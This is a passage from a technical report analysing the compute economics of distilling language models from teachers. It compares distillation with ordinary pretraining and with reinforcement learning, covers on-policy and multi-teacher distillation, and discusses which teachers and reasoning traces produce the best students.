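The break-even point follows from the cost formula. Suppose distillation on D tokens produces as good a student as ordinary training on r × D. Distillation then avoids 6 × Nₛ × (r − 1) × D operations and adds 2 × Nₜ × D for the logits, so it saves compute only if

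Nₜ / Nₛ < 3 × (r − 1)

If a teacher helps the student as much as doubling the training data would, it can have up to three times as many parameters as the student and still save compute, counting only the parameters each model uses per token. Many of the largest open models would be too large to save compute as pretraining teachers for small students, unless somebody else supplied the logits.

Busbridge and colleagues also report that a student with 500 million parameters needs about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to reach a loss of 2.4, and one with 10 billion needs about half to reach 2.2. They attach these figures to the scenario that includes the teacher's training, but they say in the preceding paragraph of their paper that distillation always takes more compute in that scenario. The figures therefore probably include the compute for the teacher's logits but not for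 its training. The 10-billion-parameter example is also an extremely short run. Under the scaling law for ordinary training, a model of that size reaches 2.2 after about 20 billion tokens, or two per parameter, whereas Alibaba prepared 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5.

When the teacher's training compute is counted, training a teacher and distilling a single student from it never beats using the same compute to train the student directly. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile for a developer that needs several students or also wants to offer the teacher to users. An open release matters most to a recipient that wants only one student, because training its own teacher for distillation would waste compute.

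### The capacity gap

Researchers call it a capacity gap when a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified mathematical model. The target is a sum of many components. The teacher can represent more of them than the student can, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. A teacher that represents more components has to give each one a smaller coefficient. The student cannot represent the additional components, so it gets only a weaker version of those it can learn. In experiments with small networks on an artificial task, student performance eventually fell as the teacher got larger. It also eventually fell when a teacher of fixed size had more training data, so the gap does not depend only on size.

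Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. For every pair they tried six values of λ and kept the best. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% for the largest. These gains are relative to a baseline of about 40%, so the best and worst differ by only about 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu describe the benchmark results as noisy. When students were tested on text from the same dataset, larger teachers mostly produced better ones.

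*Ministral 3* (2026) reports the same result for a commercial model. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, was a better teacher for pretraining a 14-billion-parameter student than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3, even without counting the larger teacher's extra compute. In post-training, however, the students did benefit from the stronger teacher. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to get around the gap between teacher and student by using an intermediate teacher about half the size of the original, but this requires another round of training. A recipient therefore cannot assume that the open model with the most embodied compute is the best teacher for pretraining.

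A student can also beat a weaker teacher. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students reached a lower loss than their smaller teachers. The fitted law cannot reproduce this, because it only adds positive terms to the teacher's loss, Lₜ. With enough further distillation, the student's loss rose back to the teacher's. Lu and Liu found that a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, smaller than the student and trained on fewer tokens, still improved benchmark accuracy by 1.3% when it had a low weight (λ = 0.2).

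Another teacher had the same size and token count as the student and differed only in its random seed. Distilling from it lowered the student's perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, by an average of 3.5% on text from other sources. The best teacher of any size lowered it by 8.9%. Some of the benefit of distillation therefore comes from training on probabilities and does not require a teacher with more embodied compute than the student.

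### Results beyond one dataset and one loss

Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say much about reasoning. Most of their models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They attribute this to C4, the web text they used for training. Their larger runs repeated some of the data, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading open models. They also did not test students trained on text generated by a teacher. Their scaling law is therefore weak evidence about the value of reasoning traces.

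Lu and Liu's results qualify the finding that only the teacher's loss matters. It held for text from the training dataset when the teacher had a high weight. On other text, smaller teachers with higher losses sometimes produced better students than larger ones, which Lu and Liu attribute to the smaller teachers having seen more tokens. They also found that mixing real tokens with teacher probabilities generally beat pure distillation, whereas *Ministral 3* reports the opposite. The results may differ because Mistral's teacher was strong, and strong teachers worked best with a high λ in Lu and Liu's experiments.

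Their results can also be used to check the break-even rule. The best distilled student had an in-domain perplexity of about 11.7. Ordinary training on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion gave 11.5, so r was below 1.6, and a teacher could save compute only if it had at most 1.8 times the student's parameters. The largest teacher had almost five times as many, and computing its logits took 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while training on the extra 30 billion tokens would have taken only 3 × 10²⁰. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised benchmark accuracy about as much as the extra tokens did, and computing its logits took only 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

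Goyal and colleagues report larger gains on reasoning problems. They trained 1-billion-parameter students on 125 billion tokens, with the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On GSM8K, distilled and ordinary students solved about the same number of problems in one attempt. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 27% at least once and the ordinary one 23%. The distilled student matched an ordinary one trained on twice as much data. But the teacher was eight times the student's size, so with r = 2, computing its logits still took more compute than the additional training would have. The additional correct answers may be worth more if the student later goes through RL.

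Goyal and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens and trained the student on the same text. The law fitted by Busbridge and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.14 here with or without distillation. The distilled student generally did better than the ordinary one on standard benchmarks but worse on some tasks that required it to find and copy information from the prompt. Goyal and colleagues explain both results by how predictable the next token is. After "I work at", many words are possible, and the teacher's probabilities carry more information than the single word in the text. When the model has to copy a name, only one token is right, and an imperfect teacher adds noise. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) supports the first half of this explanation. Its distilled students reached a given loss in fewer steps than ordinary ones, with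 the largest savings on the least predictable text.

A teacher can therefore be useful even when it saves no compute, because it helps the student learn more from each token. For a developer with plenty of chips but not enough good text, this may be a better reason to distil than saving compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that under these conditions even self-distillation, where the teacher and student are the same kind of model, can beat well-tuned ordinary training.

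### Pretraining at the scale of released models

*Ministral 3* describes much larger training runs than those in these experiments. Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from Mistral Small 3.1, training them on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. If the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, its training took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and computing the teacher's logits took another 1.4 × 10²³. Training a Qwen3 model of the same size on all 36 trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times that total. Before post-training, the two models performed similarly. Mistral's scored 67.6 on the MATH benchmark to Qwen3's 62.0, and 82.0 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, to Qwen3's 83.7.

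This factor of eight reflects more than distillation. Mistral started the student from a pruned copy of the 24-billion-parameter model, with some layers removed and others shrunk, so the student retained some of the larger model's training before distillation began. Only a recipient that has the weights can prune a model in this way. The two companies also used different data, and nobody knows how much worse Qwen3 would have been with fewer tokens.

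Pruning and distillation do not always work so well. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a published version of Llama 3.1 whose developers removed half the layers and then distilled the original model into the smaller one on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and kept about a third of the original's score on a programming test. Mistral's students trained on at least ten times as many tokens, which may account for much of the difference.

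## Experiments that compare distillation with reinforcement learning

The scaling-law experiments cover pretraining, where the alternative to distilling from a teacher is training on more text. Developers that want a model to reason usually have RL as the alternative. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab have each compared distillation with RL on models of a fixed size.

### DeepSeek's test on one base model

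DeepSeek began with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for the student in the worked example above. In one run it applied RL to this model directly, using questions in mathematics, code and science. In another it fine-tuned the same model on the roughly 800,000 samples it had assembled for R1, without RL. The RL version solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, and the distilled version solved 72.6%.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the settings of the RL run. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

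advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a sampling temperature of 1, and a small penalty (coefficient 0.001) for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek updated this copy every 400 steps. Over more than 10,000 steps, the model generated over five million answers.

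The table compares the result with R1 and the six distilled students. All figures are percentages. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
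| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B with RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter RL model on all four tests, and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat it on both mathematics tests. Among the Qwen students, the AIME score falls by 2.9 points from 32 to 14 billion parameters, by 14.2 from 14 to 7 billion, and by 26.6 from 7 to 1.5 billion. The base model matters too, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

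The 32-billion-parameter run is a single RL run, and it may understate what RL can do at this size. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it raised the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, and performance jumped. The settings for the 32-billion-parameter run include no such increase. That run also started from the raw base model, whereas DeepSeek's best model, R1, came from alternating between fine-tuning and RL.

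But RL seems to work much better on large models. Almost the same procedure raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a sparse 16-billion-parameter one failed because the answers became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. It had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%, although it had a newer base. DeepSeek concluded that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may never match distillation. If so, the replacement compute for such a student has to include training a larger model.

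### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek's students imitated finished text. On-policy distillation also uses a teacher, but it resembles RL in that the student writes the text it learns from. One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a question, and the software records the probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the whole answer once and computes its own probability for each token, given the question and everything the student has written so far.
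3. The software compares the two probabilities at every position.
4. An update to the student's weights brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the new student writes the next batch of answers.

The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is

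reverse KL = Σ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)]

summed over every possible next token k. It is zero when the two sets are identical.

Suppose only two tokens can follow "3 × 4 =", "12" and "7". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Many implementations use only the token the student wrote and give it a reward of log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. Writing "12" then gives a reward of +0.59 and writing "7" gives −1.61, for an average of −0.51, the negative of the loss. Training makes "12" more likely until the student also gives it 0.9, at which point both rewards are zero.

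Ordinary distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL instead penalises the student for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The sampled version scores only tokens that appear in the student's own text. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, so that it at least sometimes writes as the teacher does.

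*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post for Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a small student model was asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought but not the final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

RL would have given the whole answer one low reward. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. Lu describes RL as providing O(1) bits per answer and distillation as providing O(N), where N is the number of tokens. The scores of neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, so the real difference is less than a factor of N, but it is still large. GRPO can also waste a whole group of answers. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean,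 so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the compute used to generate them. In distillation, the teacher can still score each token of all 16.

The teacher also needs few chip-hours to score the student's text. By the rules given earlier, a student with 8 billion parameters takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token and train on it, and a teacher with 32 billion takes the same amount to score it. But the teacher receives the finished text and can process all the tokens in parallel, whereas the student must write them one after another. In *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran their teachers on separate servers that scored each answer as soon as it was finished. This added almost nothing to the training time, because the student was still writing other answers.

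Like other methods that match probabilities, on-policy distillation normally requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer. A developer can fine-tune a Llama student on text from a downloaded Qwen model, as DeepSeek did with R1's text, but cannot simply use the Qwen model to score the student's tokens. Workarounds include the CSD method described above and a method by Niu, Xiao and colleagues, cited in *Latent-MOPD* (2026), for on-policy distillation across model families. Without a workaround, a developer usually has to choose a teacher and student from the same family.

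### Qwen3 and the Thinking Machines replication

The best-known comparison is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The developers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on text from larger models. They trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and code questions for both.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
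|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| + RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours that RL did and gave higher scores on every test. This ratio may understate the difference in compute, since the RL model never reached the same scores. But both runs started from a distilled model, so the RL result also depended on a teacher. RL raised the distilled model's AIME 2024 score by 12.6 points, whereas DeepSeek had struggled to improve small models with RL without a teacher. This supports the idea that a distilled student gains more from later RL.

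The teachers were Alibaba's own Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, but an outsider could also distill from them, because Alibaba published the weights of both teachers and the small models.

Lu at Thinking Machines, which had no part in making Qwen3, tested on-policy distillation with the published models. Lu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, with answers by the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B. This raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. Lu then compared ways of reaching 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 steps and 77,000 prompts. Lu extrapolated that ordinary fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts in total.

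| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Further fine-tuning, to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Lu calculates from these figures that on-policy distillation takes a ninth of the compute of fine-tuning if somebody else has already written the fine-tuning data, and about a thirtieth if the recipient has to generate it. Lu also estimates that distillation takes an eighteenth of the GPU hours, but this estimate in effect leaves out the teacher's scoring.

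These ratios apply only to the last ten points. Both routes go through the same first stage of fine-tuning, and including its compute lowers the ratio from 9 to about 3.4 with ready-made data, and from 30 to about 4.4 without it. The ratios also compare two kinds of distillation. Lu did not run RL in this test but took the figure of 17,920 GPU hours from Alibaba and judged it similar to the compute needed for fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the post as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. The post does confirm that an outsider can reach 70% with little compute, but the claimed advantage over RL still depends on Alibaba's figures.

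According to a footnote in the post, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, but Lu counted the FLOP of the larger model. Using the smaller teacher's compute would raise the ratio from 9 to about 15. Qwen3-8B has the same size and architecture as the student and scores 76.0% on AIME 2024 by Alibaba's measurement, so anyone who wanted a mathematics model of that size could have downloaded the teacher and had a better model than the student without any training. The replacement compute in this experiment is therefore close to zero for a recipient of open weights, whatever the ratio to RL.

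The post's other application is more useful to a recipient. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, mixed with ordinary chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher in on-policy distillation, which raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%. Alibaba had distilled the original behaviour from larger models that it had trained with RL, and Lu largely restored it without repeating any of that training. The resulting model combined this behaviour with knowledge of the internal documents that no downloadable model offered.

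Lu also compared RL and distillation on the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Lu first trained it with RL using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. A fresh copy of the base model then learned from the RL-trained model through on-policy distillation. It matched the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with smaller batches and shorter answers, so it reduced total compute 50- to 100-fold. Lu argues that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while a student only has to learn the strategy that the search found. This is the cleanest estimate of how much compute a second developer saves on the RL stage, though Lu had to run the RL first to create the teacher.

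### New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

How much compute a teacher replaces depends on what the student learns from it. If distillation only makes the student better at using abilities it already has, RL could probably do the same, so the teacher replaces the compute of an RL run. If the teacher adds abilities that RL on the student would never produce, the recipient would need a better base model to get them without the teacher, and training one could take far more compute.

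Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability a of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A high score at large k therefore indicates that the model can solve the problem, even if it rarely does.

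*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RL and with DeepSeek's distilled student based on the same model. The paper argues that the base model's abilities limit RL, which mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already find. The distilled student scored well above the base model at both small and large k, which the paper attributes to new ways of reasoning introduced by R1's traces.

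Other researchers have disputed the claim about RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled RL did extend what a model could solve, and others whose results were more favourable to RL when they judged the reasoning as well as the answer. Judging the reasoning matters a lot for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a base model's high pass@k scores may be partly due to luck.

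*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) challenges the explanation for why distillation works. It compares DeepSeek's student with a second student that learned only from R1-style answers to questions the base model could already solve. The paper concludes that distillation extends a model's abilities by bringing new knowledge, and that new reasoning patterns alone improve accuracy without extending those abilities. But the second student's training data also excluded the hardest questions, so it is difficult to tell whether the lack of new knowledge or the lack of hard problems explains the result. Under either explanation, DeepSeek's student gained something from R1 that its base model did not have.

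The evidence about on-policy distillation is mixed. In Alibaba's comparison, RL left pass@64 unchanged on AIME, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's developers take this as a sign that the teacher widened what the student can explore. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one additional problem.

*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with eight student-teacher pairs and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Distillation raised pass@1 in all eight pairs. At the largest number of attempts, it lowered the score in three of the four mathematics pairs, by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points. It raised the score in both programming pairs and both factual-question pairs, by 7.2 to 17.8 points.

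These results are compatible because the two measures weight problems differently. Suppose distillation raises a student's chance of solving an easy problem from 50% to 70% and lowers its chance on a hard one from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 35%. With 256 attempts, however, the student was already almost certain to solve the easy problem before distillation, while its chance on the hard one drops from 92% to 23%. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem, because an update that improves the student on one problem may make it worse on another.

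The mathematics teachers in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and one was no larger than its student. They may have had little to pass on beyond what they had gained from RL. R1 is much larger, and its students were trained on text it generated. It therefore seems likely that a large open-weight teacher can add abilities to a small model, but a higher pass@1 alone is not enough evidence of this.

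### Students that surpass their teachers

A student that only copies its teacher stops improving once the two match. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, a paper from Tencent and Renmin University, found a way to continue. They showed that on-policy distillation is mathematically a form of RL in which each token's reward is log(q/r), where r is the probability under a reference model, combined with an equally weighted penalty for moving away from that model. If the reference is the teacher before its own RL, the reward measures how RL changed the teacher. They then multiplied the reward by a factor λ. When λ is greater than 1, the student aims for

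log p = log q + (λ − 1) × (log q − log r)

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The student thus moves in the same direction as the teacher did, but further. If RL raised the teacher's probability of the better of two tokens from 0.5 to 0.8, a student with λ = 1.5 aims for about 0.89.

Yang and colleagues trained specialists from one 4-billion-parameter model with separate RL runs for mathematics and code, then distilled them back into the original. With λ above 1, the student outperformed each specialist in its own field, and none of the other methods they tested did so consistently. The method also beat standard on-policy distillation with a larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In that case it worked best with the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference model, so a recipient can use the method fully only if the developer also publishes that version. Ge and colleagues found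 that this method also raises pass@1 in mathematics, but it was among several of the five variants they tested that fell below the original student at 1,024 attempts.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) use a teacher weaker than the student. The student goes through ordinary RL, with a program checking its answers. At each token, the software compares how earlier RL changed the small teacher's token probabilities with the update computed from the student's own rewards. It then enlarges the part of the update that lies along the teacher's direction of change, whether the student is moving in that direction or the opposite one. The rewards still determine the final result, so the teacher can speed up training without limiting how good the student becomes.

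With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, this method needed 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO to reach the teacher's level, and the student then surpassed it. Each update takes more compute because it also runs two versions of the teacher, from before and after the teacher's RL. By the usual rules for estimating compute, these forward passes add about a quarter to the compute for generating the student's text and training the student. Reaching the teacher's level therefore takes about 16% to 59% less compute than with GRPO, not counting the teacher's own RL.

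The compute saved grows with the amount of RL the recipient would otherwise have needed, at least until the student reaches the teacher's level. An old, small open-weight model could speed up the training of a larger successor. But the evidence so far comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the recipient still has to supply most of the RL compute.

### Several teachers for one student

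RL in mathematics needs a program that checks answers, while RL in software engineering needs an environment where the model can run code. When developers train on several subjects in a single RL run, progress in one can undo progress in another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses a separate RL run for each subject. Ma and colleagues first fine-tune one model on a broad dataset. They then train copies of it with RL, each in a different subject, and distil all these specialists into the original fine-tuned model, which is the student. For each question, only the specialist in that subject scores the student's answer.

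The method was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B with specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. On a scale where 0 is the model before RL and 1 is the level of the specialists, the student reached 0.937. One RL run on all three subjects reached 0.882, and RL on one subject after another reached 0.775. Fine-tuning on text written by the specialists, the other way to use a teacher, reached 0.824. It roughly matched the specialist in instruction-following but gained only 65% of the possible improvement in software engineering, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes over many steps.

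Xiaomi also used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the relevant specialist on five of seven tests and lower on the other two. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the student as matching or exceeding its strongest teacher in most subjects. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have also adopted the method.

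An outsider might not be able to merge several downloaded models in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that training is stable when all the teachers descend from the student's starting checkpoint, because their probabilities are close to the student's from the beginning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that results are sensitive to a mismatch between teacher and student. Companies that use MOPD control every specialist. A recipient who gets only the merged model benefits from all the RL runs behind it, but has to treat it as a single teacher.

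### The teacher's own reinforcement learning

None of these comparisons includes the RL that produced the teacher. DeepSeek's student needed no RL, but training R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 H800 hours. Ma and colleagues report that their student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples to reach the specialists' level in instruction-following and software engineering, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject. The student's total omits the samples used to train the specialists. A company that has to train its own teachers may get a better model from MOPD without saving any compute.

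Distilling Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model took 16,120 fewer GPU hours than training it with RL. If RL on the teacher took more than that, distilling this one student used more compute in total than training it with RL. Alibaba distilled six small models, and if the difference had been the same for each, the threshold would have been about 97,000 GPU hours. The company does not report the GPU hours for its teachers' RL, only that the largest model's reasoning stage ran for 170 steps on 3,995 problems.

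A recipient of the published weights doesn't have to run the teacher's RL, so it can save compute with its first student. It saves the full 16,120 hours only if it needs a student that nobody has published and would otherwise have trained that student with RL from a comparable starting checkpoint.

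## Experiments on which teachers and traces work best

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities. Many outside developers do something simpler and fine-tune a student on reasoning traces that the teacher has written, as DeepSeek did for its own students. The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the teacher answer each question several times and save the full traces.
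3. Discard traces whose final answer fails a check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a set of tests for code.
4. Discard traces that are hard to read. DeepSeek removed those that mixed languages or contained very long paragraphs.
5. Fine-tune the student on the remaining traces.

### What matters in the pipeline

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested these steps in more than 1,000 experiments. For each variant of a step, they made a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best variant of each step before testing the next. R1 wrote the traces until the final experiments, which compared teachers.

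The choice of questions made the largest difference. When R1 wrote all the answers, the best of 27 sources of code questions gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst gave 21.6. Combining the best two sources gave 41.3, but combining the best 16 gave only 36.4. Choosing code questions that a small language model rated as difficult, or maths questions that it answered at length, raised scores by 4 to 6 points over choosing at random.

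A dataset with 16 sampled answers to each question was about as good as one of the same size with a single answer to each. A developer can therefore make up for a shortage of questions by sampling more answers to each one from the teacher. Questions are often the hardest part to get, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026).

Steps 3 and 4 hardly helped. In mathematics, training on a random half of the traces gave an average of 41.6, compared with 40.0 when GPT checked the answers first, 41.1 without traces in other languages and 38.0 without traces that had long paragraphs. In an earlier version of the dataset, removing wrong answers raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's from 45.0 to 41.9. Some of the traces that DeepSeek discarded might therefore have been useful,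 at least for its smaller students.

The final dataset, OpenThoughts 3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. According to its dataset card, the examples come from 75,000 questions that Alibaba's QwQ-32B answered 16 times each. A sample of 12,000 complete traces averaged about 11,600 tokens each, which suggests a total of about 14 billion tokens, somewhat above Lambert's figure of 10 billion.

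A 7-billion-parameter student trained on all of it averaged 55.3 on 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size. Differences in evaluation account for some of this gap. For example, Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%.

### The strongest teacher is often not the best one

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1. Its students averaged 44.2 on code questions and 44.2 on maths questions, while R1's students averaged 42.3 and 41.6. R1 has about twenty times as many parameters, however, and scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on the 12 tests, at 65.3 against 64.2.

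The result is less surprising than it sounds, because QwQ-32B matched or beat R1 on seven of the 12 tests, including every maths test. R1's higher average comes mainly from science and one programming test. QwQ-32B also didn't embody much less compute than R1, since Alibaba built it on Qwen2.5-32B, whose pretraining took nearly as much compute as all of R1's training. The experiment shows that a smaller model can be a better teacher, but it is a poor test of whether embodied compute matters.

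Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Law*, also found QwQ-32B a better teacher than R1, using 1,000 maths questions and three students of 14 or 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B's students scored 6 to 10 points higher than R1's on AIME 2024, though R1's did better in a few comparisons on other tests. For one student, they also tried Qwen3-235B-A22B as a teacher. It solved 86% of AIME 2024 itself, against 76% for QwQ-32B, but its student did slightly worse than QwQ-32B's on that test and clearly worse on AIME 2025.

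Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's traces. They repeated the experiment three times with newly generated traces. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for six of the teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama 3.1 8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
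|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter teacher beat R1 for four of the five students, though by only 0.1 points for the Llama student. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and its Qwen2.5-7B student's score is about 0.05, which is practically zero. The correlation between the teacher's size and the student's score is about −0.3.

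Here the teachers' training compute does differ. If both Qwen3 teachers were trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba prepared, pretraining took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP for the small one and 4.8 × 10²⁴, more than five times as much, for the large one, which uses 22 billion parameters per token. Yet all five of the large teacher's students were worse, by 5 to 8.5 points. The compute that traces transfer therefore does not scale with the compute used to train the teacher.

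But large models may still be needed to produce good small teachers. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models partly by distilling larger ones, so the small teacher's traces probably depend partly on the large models' training.

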